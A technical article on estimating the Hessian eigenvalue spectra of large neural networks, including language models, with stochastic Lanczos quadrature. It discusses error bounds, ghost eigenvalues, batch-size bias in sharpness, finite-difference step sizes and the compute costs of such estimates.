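Outliers converge first because Lanczos approximates eigenvectors with combinations of q₁, Hq₁, …, Hᵐ⁻¹q₁. Each combination equals p(H)q₁ for some polynomial p of degree below m, and p(H) scales the component along each eigenvector by p(λ), where λ is its eigenvalue. A low-degree polynomial can be large at an isolated eigenvalue and small at all the others, but it cannot do this for an eigenvalue with close neighbours on both sides.

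Suppose that the largest eigenvalue of a 7-billion-parameter model's Hessian is twice the next largest and that none are negative. A random vector typically has about one seven-billionth of its squared length along the top eigenvector. Even if every other eigenvalue were as large as the second, about 10 Lanczos steps would estimate λ_max to within 1%. Power iteration would need about 20 Hessian-vector products, because after m products it can only use the polynomial λᵐ⁻¹.

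Every Ritz value equals vᵀHv for some unit vector v, so it must lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of H. If the Hessian-vector products are accurate, a Ritz value of −50 therefore proves that H has an eigenvalue of −50 or lower, even after only a few steps.

### From one probe to a spectral density

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature uses the same recurrence to estimate the whole eigenvalue distribution. The squared components wᵢ of a random unit vector q along the eigenvectors sum to 1, and each has expected value 1/N. A distribution that puts weight wᵢ at each eigenvalue λᵢ is therefore an unbiased estimate of the spectral density. Lanczos approximates this distribution by weighting each Ritz value by the squared first entry of the matching unit eigenvector of T. Averaging these approximations over several probes gives the final estimate.

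In the four-row example, three steps put 25% of the weight at 7.999, 39% at 0.77 and 36% at −0.85. The true distribution has 25% at each of 8, 1, 0 and −1.

The approximation works by matching moments, the averages of λ, λ², λ³ and so on. The k-th moment of the weighted distribution is qᵀHᵏq. T reproduces the action of H exactly on the vectors q, Hq, …, Hᵐ⁻¹q, as long as the result stays within their span. It also gives the correct value of uᵀHv for any two vectors u and v in the span. For k up to 2m − 1, we can write Hᵏ as HⁱHHʲ with i and j no larger than m − 1, so the k-th moment is uᵀHv with u = Hⁱq and v = Hʲq, both in the span. So m steps match every moment up to k = 2m − 1. In the example, two steps give the exact mean (2), mean square (16.5) and mean cube (128).

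T has only m eigenvalues, so each probe gives at most m points to represent the Hessian's N eigenvalues. Plots usually replace each point with a narrow bell curve, and the resulting smooth line hides how few points there are. Outliers that have converged correspond to Hessian eigenvalues, but points in the bulk do not, although Yao and colleagues write in a caption that every point in one of their density plots does.

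Adding probes usually helps much less than adding Lanczos steps, because even one probe has little sampling error. In *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation*, Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru (2021) derive the distribution of the weight that a random probe gives to eigenvalues below any threshold. If a fraction p of the N eigenvalues lies below the threshold, the variance of this weight is 2p(1 − p)/(N + 2). For a model with 7 billion parameters, the standard deviation is below 0.001 percentage points.

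The estimated weight of a single outlier is far noisier. It averages 1/N with a standard deviation of about √2/N, a relative error of 141%. One probe can therefore locate an outlier accurately without showing whether it is one eigenvalue or three close together. Averaging over 50 probes would reduce the relative error to 20%.

### What the error guarantees mean

Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru measure error by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the eigenvalues would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that this distance is very likely to be at most t times the eigenvalue range, λ_max − λ_min, after slightly more than 12/t steps. Larger models need fewer probes. For 7 billion parameters and a 1% chance of failure, one probe is enough for up to about 95,000 steps. *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* (2024) gives the same scaling, with an error of order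 ε from one random vector and about 1/ε matrix-vector products.

For 100 steps, the error is guaranteed to be at most 12% of the eigenvalue range. A tighter proof could lower this figure, but the bound would still scale as 1/m, where m is the number of steps. If the eigenvalues are spread evenly over the range, each of the estimate's m points has to represent an interval of width range/m. The average distance from an eigenvalue to its point is then at least a quarter of that width. Chen and colleagues use this argument to show that no better rate can hold for all matrices.

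Ubaru, Chen and Saad analysed averages of smooth functions of the eigenvalues in 2017, and these have a different kind of guarantee. Replacing each eigenvalue with a bell curve of width σ makes the density smooth. For this smoothed density, Ghorbani and colleagues quote a bound of c/((ρ² − 1)ρ²ᵐ) on the error from one probe, where m is the number of steps and ρ is greater than 1. The error therefore falls exponentially with m, but ρ approaches 1 as the curves become narrower, so recovering finer detail takes more steps.

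Ghorbani and colleagues checked this in 2019 on a handwritten-digit classifier with 15,910 parameters, few enough to compute every eigenvalue exactly. With bell curves of width 0.003, 80 steps reproduced the blurred density for a given probe to about 10⁻¹⁴, the limit of double-precision arithmetic. With ten probes and 90 steps, the area between the estimated and exact curves was 0.0012, compared with an area of 1 under each curve. This was good evidence that the method and their code worked, but it doesn't show that the same number of steps would be enough for a large language model. In Mistral 7B, for example, a width of 0.003 would be less than a millionth of the range from zero to λ_max.

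### Near-zero eigenvalues in Mistral 7B

Klochkov and Liu estimate that the Gauss-Newton matrix of Mistral 7B has a λ_max near 5,600 and a mean eigenvalue of about 8 × 10⁻⁵. With 100 steps, the resolution in the interior of the spectrum is about 5,600/100 = 56, which is about 700,000 times the mean eigenvalue.

Ritz values can separate eigenvalues more finely near the ends of the range, down to gaps of roughly the range divided by m². G has no negative eigenvalues, so zero lies at the lower end of its range, where the resolution is about 0.56, still 7,000 times the mean. The full Hessian has large eigenvalues of both signs, so zero lies in the interior of its range and the coarser figure applies.

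These figures are rules of thumb, because Lanczos adapts to the matrix. Once it has found a handful of outliers, it can place its remaining points in the bulk. But a language model may have thousands of outliers, and 100 steps cannot find them all. Meterez and colleagues needed 1,200 products to resolve values 1.5 million times smaller than the largest, which fits the m² rule well, since 1,200² is about 1.4 million.

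The Wasserstein guarantee is too loose to be useful at this scale. Guessing that all of Mistral's eigenvalues are zero would give a Wasserstein error equal to the mean eigenvalue, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the range. The guarantee for 100 steps is eight million times larger, and it would take about 800 million steps to guarantee a smaller error than this guess. The actual output is much closer to the true spectrum than the guarantee requires, because it matches the mean, but a low Wasserstein error is not evidence that the bulk is correct. *Randomized matrix-free quadrature* (2022) warns that this distance may be unsuitable when one region of a distribution needs much higher precision than the others.

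The trace alone limits how many eigenvalues can be large. Mistral's trace is about 573,000, so at most about a million eigenvalues can exceed 0.56, and at least 99.98% of the 7 billion must be smaller. But 100 Lanczos steps cannot determine whether a typical eigenvalue is 10⁻⁵, 10⁻¹² or exactly zero, so they cannot determine the matrix's rank (its number of nonzero eigenvalues) or the number of exactly flat directions.

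One can count the directions with curvature below a stated threshold if the threshold is coarse enough. Chen and colleagues show that the weight below any threshold lies between two sums of Ritz weights, which differ by the combined weight of the two Ritz values on either side of the threshold. They used these bounds to show with 99% confidence that roughly 94% to 99% of the eigenvalues for ResNet20, an image classifier, lay between −0.1 and 0.1. A claim about flat directions should include a threshold and an interval like these.

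The unresolved eigenvalues matter most for calculations with the inverse, because inversion turns the smallest eigenvalues into the largest. Fifen, Karambal and Hennig (2026), in *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra*, note that the usual Lanczos approximation of an inverse assigns zero to every direction outside the m it has explored. They add an estimate of the missing part from further random probes restricted to the unexplored directions. This estimate spreads most of the missing part evenly over those directions, so it can correct their total contribution but does not identify the individual small eigenvalues.

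### Ghost eigenvalues

The Lanczos recurrence subtracts components along only the last two vectors because the others are zero in exact arithmetic. Once a Ritz value has converged to an outlier, later vectors should have no component along its eigenvector, but rounding errors reintroduce a small one. Repeated multiplication by H amplifies this component until Lanczos produces a duplicate of the same eigenvalue, called a ghost eigenvalue.

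The standard remedy is full reorthogonalization, which subtracts from each new vector its components along all previous ones, so every vector must be stored. For a 7-billion-parameter model at four bytes per number, 100 vectors take 2.8 terabytes. Granziol and Juarev found that storing the vectors in 16-bit precision, which halves the memory, barely changed the spectrum of a 160-million-parameter model when the other Lanczos arithmetic stayed in 32-bit.

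Ghosts distort a density less than a count of outliers, because the copies tend to share the weight of the original eigenvalue, so the total weight near it stays about right. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, ran 25 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with and without reorthogonalization. Without it, several ghosts appeared, but the range and the general shape of the bulk remained. He recommends fewer than 20 steps when reorthogonalization is impractical, and often uses 10. This avoids most ghosts but makes the spectrum even coarser.

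The weights can help identify ghosts. A real eigenvalue has an average weight of 1/N, and weights thousands of times smaller are rare. In one run, Granziol dismissed an outlier as a probable ghost because its weight was only 10⁻²⁷. His spectrum for a 70-billion-parameter model, computed on a sample of news text, has Ritz values at −72,160 and −71,472. The second has about 1/12,000 of the average weight. A real eigenvalue would have a weight that small less than 1% of the time, so the second value is probably an artefact.

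### Sketching the largest eigenvalue

Klochkov and Liu estimated λ_max without the recurrence, using a method from Swartworth and Woodruff's *Optimal Eigenvalue Approximation via Sketching* (2023). The method draws a d × N matrix Φ of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/d, then computes the d × d matrix ΦHΦᵀ, which is much smaller than H. This takes d Hessian-vector products, one for each row of Φ.

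The method works because random projection nearly preserves lengths and angles. Each eigenvector of H becomes a vector of d numbers with length close to 1, and the projections of different eigenvectors remain almost perpendicular. The top eigenvalues of the small matrix are therefore close to those of H once we subtract the nearly uniform shift of about tr H/d that the many small eigenvalues add.

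The remaining error is at most a constant times ‖H‖_F/√d. Klochkov and Liu suggest that d = 5,000 should be enough. Without the constant, their Frobenius norms then give an error of about 350 for Mistral, or 6% of its λ_max of 5,600, and about 5% for OPT and 3% for Llama-1. These figures do not include variation between batches. Klochkov and Liu also cut each text to 256 tokens (words or word fragments), so the λ_max for Mistral describes the loss on short passages.

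Five thousand products is a lot for one number that a few dozen Lanczos steps would usually give. But the products in sketching are independent, so they can run in parallel, and a program can regenerate the rows of Φ from a random seed whenever it needs them.

### Spectra of models with 70 and 120 billion parameters

Granziol's 70-billion-parameter model was a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model. On a quarter of the WikiText-2 dataset, ten Lanczos steps with a single probe gave Ritz values from −82,222 to 21,408, with almost all the weight on one value, 0.0145. On 1% of a news dataset, almost all the weight was on 0.0000011.

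The two central values differ by a factor of 13,000, but the difference is probably not meaningful. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can shift every Ritz value by roughly 10⁻⁷ times the largest one. Here that shift is about 0.01, so both values are compatible with zero. Granziol compared the smaller value with 10⁻⁷ itself, without scaling by the largest Ritz value, and left open whether it should count as zero.

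The WikiText run does give a range for the bulk as a whole. The Ritz values on either side of the central one were −7,015 and 4,249, and by Chen and colleagues' bounds, practically all the eigenvalues lie between them. The nine Ritz values other than the central one have a combined weight of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so at most about 50 of the 70 billion eigenvalues can lie outside that range.

Granziol and Juarev describe their spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model as the first at that scale for this kind of language model. They used WikiText-2 in sequences of 64 tokens and took ten Lanczos steps without reorthogonalization. They argue that ten steps are too few for rounding errors to distort the result visibly. That is a fair response to concerns about ghost eigenvalues, but the resolution is still low because each probe gives at most ten points for 120 billion eigenvalues. The plot can show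 that nearly all the eigenvalues are small compared with the extremes, and that the extremes are roughly where the outermost points lie. It is too coarse to show the shape of the density between the points, the number of outliers or the rank.

The plot's most striking feature is a set of very large negative eigenvalues, and the method supports their existence. Ritz values cannot lie below the smallest true eigenvalue, so too few steps would make the most negative eigenvalue look less extreme than it is. The loss on the sampled text therefore curves downwards in some direction at least as strongly as the plot shows, unless the large negative values came from errors in the Hessian-vector products, which were computed by subtracting gradients.

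It is much less certain that the same would hold on the model's training data. In *HessFormer*, Granziol took 20 steps on Pythia 12B, whose training data is public. The negative eigenvalues disappeared when he used a larger sample of that data, but large negative eigenvalues remained on Wikipedia text, which he treats as outside the training data. For the 120-billion-parameter model, Granziol and Juarev did not know the training data and lacked the resources to vary the sample size, and they call the plot "only indicative".

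They nevertheless conclude that the model has clearly not memorized the text, because the loss still has directions of steep descent. They suggest that this lack of memorization may help explain hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods. Near-certain predictions would make the residual R negligible and leave no large negative eigenvalues. But with sequences of 64 tokens, the model has to predict many words from very little context. Even a model that had memorized a passage could not reliably predict its opening words, and those errors contribute to R. The negative eigenvalues show only that some predictions were uncertain or wrong, which is true of any language model on ordinary text.

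Testing the most negative direction would take only a few more Hessian-vector products. Rerunning the recurrence from the same starting vector would allow the unit vector v for the lowest Ritz value to be built without storing all the Lanczos vectors at once. Computing vᵀHv on fresh text with longer sequences would show whether the downward curvature extends beyond the original sample.

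## Which errors remain however many random probes are used?

More probes and Lanczos steps bring an estimate closer to the true value for the matrix the program multiplies by, but that matrix is rarely the Hessian of the full training loss. It usually comes from a sample of the data, rounding introduces error into every product, and settings such as dropout change the loss function. Extra probes don't reduce these errors.

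### Why sharpness on a batch is too high

Let H_B be the Hessian of the loss on a random batch of B examples. Each entry of H_B is an average over the batch, so its expected value is the corresponding entry of H. The trace is a sum of entries, so the expected value of tr H_B is tr H. For a single batch, tr H_B may be far from tr H, as it was for Llama-1, but the errors average out over many batches.

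The sharpness of a batch is higher, on average, than the sharpness of the full data, because sharpness is a maximum. For a batch with Hessian H_B, it is λ_max(H_B), the largest value of vᵀH_Bv over all unit vectors v. If v₁ is the top eigenvector of the full Hessian H, then v₁ᵀH_Bv₁ averages to λ_max(H) over batches, but on any one batch some other direction usually has higher curvature than v₁. The trace does not have this bias because it is a linear function of the matrix, while λ_max is convex. The most negative eigenvalue of a batch is too negative on average, for the same reason.

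Suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results, and its two training examples have inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2). If the loss is half the squared error, averaged over examples, the Hessian has diagonal (4, 0) on the first example, (0, 4) on the second and (2, 2) on both together, with zeros elsewhere. The trace is 4 in all three cases, but the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue) is 2 on the full data and 4 on either example alone. Averaging the sharpness over any number of one-example batches therefore gives 4 instead of 2.

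Running Lanczos separately on ten batches and averaging the ten sharpness values does not reduce the bias. Averaging the ten batches' Hessian-vector products at every step of a single Lanczos run instead takes about the same amount of computation and gives the sharpness of a batch ten times as large.

### How large the excess is

Granziol, Zohren and Roberts (2020), in *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size*, derived a formula for the excess. They treat the batch Hessian as the full Hessian plus a random matrix whose entries have variance σ²/b. Here σ² is the variance of one Hessian entry between training examples, and b = B/(1 − B/n), which is close to B when the batch is a small part of the n training examples. With N parameters, define s² = Nσ²/b. The eigenvalues of the random matrix then fill the range from −2s to 2s. If the full data has sharpness λ, the batch has sharpness

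λ + s²/λ if λ > s, and 2s otherwise.

The term s²/λ is the sum of many small effects. The random matrix links v₁ to each of the N other directions, and a link of size e raises the top eigenvalue by about e²/λ when the other direction has almost no curvature. The squares of the N link sizes add up to s². The links also tilt the top eigenvector, so only a fraction 1 − s²/λ² of its squared length remains along v₁. The curvature along the tilted direction on the full data is therefore only λ − s²/λ.

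For example, suppose the full sharpness is 100 and s is 50 at a batch size of 128. Ignoring the factor 1 − B/n, the formulas give these values:

| Batch size | s | Sharpness on the batch | Curvature along the same direction on the full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 141 | 283 | about 0 |
| 64 | 71 | 150 | 50 |
| 128 | 50 | 125 | 75 |
| 512 | 25 | 106 | 94 |
| 2,048 | 12.5 | 102 | 98 |

At a batch size of 16, the measured sharpness is the upper edge of the noise's eigenvalue spectrum and is unrelated to the true sharpness. The corresponding direction is random.

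The derivation assumes that H has low rank, that the entries of the random part have similar variances and are only weakly dependent, and that N and B are both very large. The assumption about the random part is doubtful for real networks. For a network with 15.3 million parameters, the theory spreads the noise over all 15.3 million directions, but with 100 classes, the Gauss-Newton matrix of 128 images has rank at most 12,800.

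Granziol and colleagues nevertheless found reasonable agreement on a network of that size, VGG-16, trained on the CIFAR-100 image dataset. They averaged the sharpness over ten batches of 128 images and predicted it from the full-data sharpness and the measured variance of the Hessian. The predictions fell within one standard deviation of the batch values. This is a loose test because the batch values varied a lot, and they put the correction for finite batches at about 30% for a batch size of 128. A version of the theory for G, in which the noise cannot produce negative eigenvalues, fitted better.

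The gap between batch and full sharpness also widened during training as the variance of the Hessian grew, slowly at first and then very rapidly once the learning rate began to fall. In a study that tracks sharpness on batches of a fixed size, the loss would appear to become sharper, but part of the measured increase would come from growing differences between batches.

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, measured how the gap depends on the batch size B. For a fixed network, it shrank as 1/B or 1/√B. When they trained a separate network at each batch size, the gap at the end of training shrank roughly as 1/B^0.7. If the gap shrinks as 1/B, doubling the sharpness measured at batch size 2B and subtracting the sharpness measured at B removes the bias. In the example, this gives 2 × 112.5 − 125 = 100. If the gap shrinks as 1/√B, the same calculation removes only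 59% of the bias.

### Fixed batches, fresh batches and Pythia

Another way to detect the bias is to find the sharpest direction on one sample and measure the curvature along it on another. Alexander Itin did this with small image classifiers in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (October 2026). He ran Lanczos on eight fixed batches of 128 images, then measured the curvature along the resulting directions on 32 fresh batches. The median curvature on the fresh batches was about 0.79 times the fixed-batch value.

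The 21% drop overstates the bias. No unit vector v can make vᵀHv larger than λ_max(H), so the fresh value is too low on average. The fixed-batch value is too high on average, so the true sharpness should lie between 79% and 100% of it. In the theory of Granziol and colleagues, the true value is halfway between the two measurements. If that theory applies to Itin's networks, Lanczos on 1,024 images overestimated their sharpness by about 12%.

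One of Itin's runs shows that a small sample can also err in the other direction. The measured curvature along the average gradient was about 11 times the largest eigenvalue Lanczos found, which would be impossible if both values were exact and came from the same matrix. He suggests that Lanczos on eight batches may have missed the sharpest direction, or that he may have underestimated the gradient's length, and he excludes the run from his claims about the spectrum. Comparing λ_max with the curvature along the gradient takes only one extra Hessian-vector product and can catch such errors.

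Granziol and Juarev found that the spectrum depended much less on the sample. They estimated it for Pythia-160M, a small language model, on 1,000 texts from its training data and again on 30 times as many, and the two spectra looked almost the same. They conclude that Hessian entries vary little between examples, and that curvature-based methods should therefore work well with small batches.

The two findings are compatible for three reasons. First, each text contained up to 2,048 tokens, so even the smaller sample had up to about two million predictions, compared with 1,024 in Itin's fixed batches. Second, under the 1/B rule, multiplying the data by 30 would reduce a 12% excess to 0.4%, which would lower the largest eigenvalue by about a tenth, a change that is easy to miss when comparing two plots of a spectrum. Third, Hessian entries may vary less between texts than between images, which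 is Granziol and Juarev's explanation.

Their result is good evidence that 1,000 long texts are enough to estimate the general shape of this model's spectrum, but weak evidence about batches of 8 or 32 texts, which they did not compare. It may not apply to larger models either. The negative eigenvalues of Pythia 12B disappeared on a larger sample, as we would expect if the smaller sample had exaggerated them. Measuring the top directions of Pythia-160M again on fresh text would settle the question for that model.

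The batch value is the right one for some questions, such as whether a training step is stable, because each step follows the gradient of one batch and the curvature of that batch's loss matters for stability. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) therefore reports two values for each run, one from the full training set and one from the batch used at each step. Claims about the trained network itself, such as how well it generalizes, need the full-data value.

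### Choosing a step size for finite differences

Most Hessian-vector products for very large models come from subtracting two gradients, g(θ + εv) and g(θ − εv), and dividing by 2ε. For a unit vector v, a Taylor expansion gives

g(θ ± εv) = g ± εHv + (ε²/2)S ± (ε³/6)T + …,

where S and T are the second and third derivatives of the gradient along v. The subtraction cancels g and S. After division by 2ε, what remains is Hv plus an error of (ε²/6)T, called the truncation error. In the two-weight network, this central difference gives exactly (1, −2) for v = (1, 0), because T is zero in that direction. The one-sided difference gave (1, −1.99).

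Rounding adds a second error. If arithmetic has relative precision u, each gradient is off by about u‖g‖, and dividing by ε magnifies this. The total error is roughly

(ε²/6)‖T‖ + u‖g‖/ε.

A large step increases the first term and a small step increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best step of ε = (3u‖g‖/‖T‖)^(1/3), at which the error is ½ε²‖T‖. If ‖g‖ and ‖T‖ both equal 1, then in 32-bit arithmetic (float32), u is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the best step is 0.007 and the error is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. With the same norms in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, u is about 0.0039, so the best step is 0.23 and the error is 0.026. Both errors match the orders of magnitude that Granziol and Juarev give.

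How much these errors matter depends on the length of Hv. For a random unit vector, ‖Gv‖ is about ‖G‖_F/√N. By Klochkov and Liu's estimates, this is 0.27 for Mistral 7B, 0.08 for OPT 1.3B and 0.04 for Llama-1 7B. With the same values of ‖g‖ and ‖T‖, a bfloat16 error would be a tenth of the product for Mistral and more than half of it for Llama-1. A float32 error would be less than 0.1% of it in all three models.

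Averaging over more probes may partly cancel the rounding errors in finite-difference estimates, but it does not remove the truncation error, which depends systematically on the loss. A step size that works in one floating-point format can be useless in another. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the rounding error is about 0.001‖g‖ in float32 and 39‖g‖ in bfloat16.

### Outliers that depend on the step size

Granziol and Juarev tried different step sizes on Pythia-160M, with full reorthogonalization to prevent ghost eigenvalues. Separate outliers appeared only for steps between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. The spectrum of the larger Pythia-1.4B was also fairly consistent between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³.

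Their own rule of thumb for float32 recommends steps between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², and a step at the upper end of that range would have made the measurement fail. The rule assumes that ‖g‖ and ‖T‖ are similar in size. A best step of 10⁻³ or less implies that ‖T‖ is more than 300 times ‖g‖ along the directions that matter. Neither quantity is usually known in advance. T also varies between directions, so no single step can be best for every product in a Lanczos run.

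A badly chosen step is hard to notice because Lanczos still returns a smooth, plausible density. A researcher who tried only ε = 10⁻² might report that the model has no outliers. The simplest safeguard is to repeat the estimate with steps a few times larger and smaller, and to trust only the features that stay the same.

The derivation above includes rounding error in the gradients but not in the perturbed weights. A typical entry of a random unit vector has magnitude 1/√N, so for Pythia-160M a step of 10⁻⁵ changes a typical weight by about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ before rounding. Neighbouring float32 numbers near 0.02, a common size for a weight, are 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so rounding would leave about three quarters of the weights of that size unchanged. This may have contributed to the failure at 10⁻⁵.

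The problem gets worse as models get larger. Granziol and Juarev used ε = 10⁻⁴ for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model, which changes a typical weight by only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. With a random starting vector, more than 99% of the weights near 0.02 would stay the same even in float32. Smaller weights would still change because float32 numbers are closer together near zero. The run's first product therefore probably measured curvature along a direction quite different from the intended one. Repeating a few products with a step ten times as large would show how much this matters.

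Finite differences also measure curvature averaged over a short interval rather than at a point. The difference of gradients, divided by 2ε, is exactly the average of H(θ + tv)v for t between −ε and ε. For example, ripples of the form 0.001 sin(100x) change the loss by at most 0.001 but contribute up to 10 to the curvature at a point. Averaging over steps of 0.1 in each direction reduces that contribution to at most about 0.5. Someone who wants to know how the loss changes over training steps of that length may prefer the average, but listing it beside exact curvatures from other studies would be misleading.

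### Why fused attention kernels get in the way

Automatic differentiation requires no step size, but it often fails on the software that trains large models. In a transformer, attention combines information from different tokens by comparing each token with every earlier one. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the full table of comparisons has 4.2 million entries in each attention head. A fused kernel such as FlashAttention saves a great deal of memory by computing the result in small blocks and never storing the table.

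Programmers have to write the derivative of such a kernel by hand, because the framework has no access to the steps inside it. They usually write only the first derivative, which is all that training needs. A Hessian-vector product needs the derivative of the gradient, and therefore a derivative of that handwritten code. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why most studies of sharpness have stayed near 10 million parameters.

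Researchers can switch to ordinary attention, which supports second derivatives but needs much more memory, or they can subtract gradients, which works with any kernel. But fused kernels usually run in 16-bit precision, where subtracting gradients is least accurate.

### Curvature at the kinks of ReLU networks

Even exact arithmetic on the full data can give a different matrix from the intended one. For example, Dauphin and colleagues found that automatic differentiation misses the curvature at the kinks of ReLU units. Itin distinguishes the average of the Hessians of individual examples, which automatic differentiation returns, from the Hessian of the average loss over all possible inputs. The two are equal for smooth networks but can differ even in sign for ReLU networks.

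Suppose a unit outputs x + b when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The only parameter is b, the target is always 2, and the inputs x are spread evenly between −1 and 1. At b = 0, half the inputs activate the unit. With squared error, the second derivative is 1 for those inputs and 0 for the others, so automatic differentiation gives a curvature of 0.5.

But increasing b also activates the unit for inputs just below zero. The unit's output there is close to 0, so its error is −2, and each newly active input contributes −2 to the slope. The share of active inputs grows at a rate of ½ per unit of b, which adds −2 × ½ = −1 to the curvature. The curvature of the average loss is therefore 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Consistent with this, the slope falls from −0.75 at b = 0 to −0.7975 at b = 0.1. The curvature of 0.5 from automatic differentiation would instead give a slope of −0.70 at b = 0.1.

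With a finite training set, automatic differentiation is correct at almost every value of b, because no input lies exactly on the kink. But the slope jumps whenever b passes a value at which another input becomes active, and the computed curvature misses these jumps. With 1,000 evenly spaced inputs, increasing b by 0.1 crosses 50 jumps. Finite differences with ε = 0.1 include the jumps and give about −0.5, while those with ε = 10⁻⁴ usually cross none and give 0.5.

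Itin measured how much this matters in trained networks by comparing the actual change in the loss along training steps with the change predicted from the slope and the computed curvature. For a smooth loss, halving the step should halve the prediction error as a share of the curvature term. In a small residual network with ReLU units, at low learning rates, this share stayed nearly constant down to a sixteenth of a step, which indicates that part of the curvature was missing from the computed value. The computed curvature along the step was 7 to 12% too high. With Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, the error almost disappeared for small steps.

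In a somewhat larger network, with 176,178 parameters, the computed curvature was about four times the actual curvature. That figure comes from a single run, the one that also gave the impossible eigenvalue. An independent calculation from the balance of gains and losses during the run gives it some support, with a ratio of actual to computed curvature of 0.273, close to the original 0.268. The missing curvature can be negative or positive, depending on the network's errors at the kinks. It was positive in one of Itin's pilot experiments.

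Most current language models use smooth activation functions, so they avoid this problem. OPT 1.3B uses ReLU, but Klochkov and Liu estimated G, which requires only first derivatives of the outputs. Models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, have a related problem. A small change in the parameters can send a token to a different expert, which makes the loss and its gradient jump. Automatic differentiation ignores these jumps, and finite differences divide them by 2ε. OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model uses experts, so some of the extreme eigenvalues that Granziol and Juarev found may come from these jumps.

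### Settings that change the matrix

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's activations during training and scales up the rest to keep the average the same. This usually changes the curvature. For example, with squared error and 10% dropout, a single weight with input 1 is active 90% of the time, and its effect is then multiplied by 1/0.9. The average curvature is therefore 0.9 × (1/0.9)² = 1.11, compared with 1 in evaluation mode, which turns dropout off.

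Dropout also makes each product random. If the dropped activations change between two Lanczos steps, the results do not describe any single matrix. The effect on finite differences is worse, because if the two gradients are computed with different activations dropped, dividing by 2ε at ε = 10⁻⁴ magnifies the difference by a factor of 5,000. Resetting the random seed before every gradient avoids this, but the result then describes the network with only one set of activations dropped.

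The Hessian also depends on whether batch normalization is in training or evaluation mode. In training mode, it rescales activations using their mean and spread over the current batch. Doubling the weights that feed into it then leaves the output unchanged, so the curvature in the direction that scales those weights together is zero. In evaluation mode, it uses stored averages, and the same change in the weights generally does affect the output. Training mode also makes the loss on each example depend on the rest of the batch, so averaging the trace over many batches gives the trace for the expected loss of a random batch. Itin distinguishes this from the loss of the whole training set treated as one batch. Switching modes does not remove the batch bias. In a 110-layer network, Granziol and colleagues found that batches of 128 images widened the spectrum considerably in both modes.

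Weight decay can change the trace a lot while leaving the sharpness almost unchanged. If the program includes a penalty of ½γ‖θ‖² in the loss, every eigenvalue increases by γ. For the VGG-16 network above, where γ was 0.0005, including the penalty would raise the sharpness by 0.0005 and the trace by about 7,600.

For language models, the Hessian also depends on the choice of text. Kalra and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss on one dataset along the updates from training on another, and found that it fell as the training mix included more of the original pre-training data. Text length has an effect too, as with the short sequences used for the 120-billion-parameter model. The average prediction has about 32 tokens of context in a 64-token text and about 1,024 in a 2,048-token text. Studies also differ in which tokens they include in the loss. When Granziol and Juarev fine-tuned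 a model to write code, they kept it in training mode and included only the solution tokens. Including the prompts would have given a different Hessian for the same parameters.

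## What does a reliable estimate cost, and can a cheaper measure replace it?

Estimating the eigenvalue spectrum of a 32-billion-parameter model at one checkpoint, using a small sample of text, takes hours on a server with eight GPUs. Tracking curvature through a whole training run requires a faster measure. One candidate, critical sharpness, takes about as much compute as a single Hessian-vector product. It can differ a lot from λ_max, but researchers have used it to track changes in curvature in a 7-billion-parameter model.

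### Hours and terabytes

The running time of stochastic Lanczos quadrature is approximately

number of probes × Lanczos steps per probe × time per product.

With finite differences, a Hessian-vector product takes two gradient computations. Granziol and Juarev found that the rest of the Lanczos arithmetic added only 1 to 2%. Automatic differentiation is slower. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) count the matrix multiplications for one linear layer. A gradient takes three, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, while a Hessian-vector product takes nine, as many as three gradients.

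Granziol and Juarev measured 22.21 seconds per Hessian-vector product for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight GPUs, with a batch of 80 texts. At that speed, ten probes of 100 steps each would require 1,000 products and take about 6.2 hours. They also report 9.36 seconds per product for a batch of 64 on eight GPUs, which would reduce the total to 2.6 hours. The smaller batch explains only part of the difference, so six hours is a rough figure.

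The time per product grows in proportion to the amount of text. Each product takes 22.21 seconds with 80 texts, so using 1,000 texts would raise the total to 77 hours. Lanczos steps have to run one after another, but different probes can run at the same time, so ten such servers could finish the original 80-text job in 37 minutes.

Memory use grows with the number of Lanczos steps, because preventing ghost eigenvalues requires storing every Lanczos vector. For 7 billion parameters, 100 steps and 2 bytes per number, the vectors take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the 1.12 terabytes on the eight GPUs that Granziol used. The server's 2 terabytes of ordinary memory could hold them, but the program would have to move them to the GPUs at every step. Additional probes don't need more memory if they run one after another, since they can reuse the same space. Even without storing the vectors, each of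 Granziol's runs took three hours, with only one probe and no repeats using other random seeds.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Running ten probes of 100 steps on 80 texts is a poor use of six hours, whichever quantity one wants to estimate. The table shows better ways to use the same time, which is enough for 1,000 products on 80 texts each.

| Quantity | Probes | Steps per probe | Texts per product | Main remaining error |
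|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 1,000 | 1 | 80, new for each probe | Variation between texts |
| λ_max | 1 | 20 | 3,800, plus one product on 3,800 new texts | Upward bias from the sample |
| Spectral density | 1 | 100 | 800 | Poor resolution near zero |

For a trace, suppose each of m products uses a new Gaussian probe and B new texts. The variance of the average is then

(σ² + 2S)/(mB) + 2‖H‖_F²/m,

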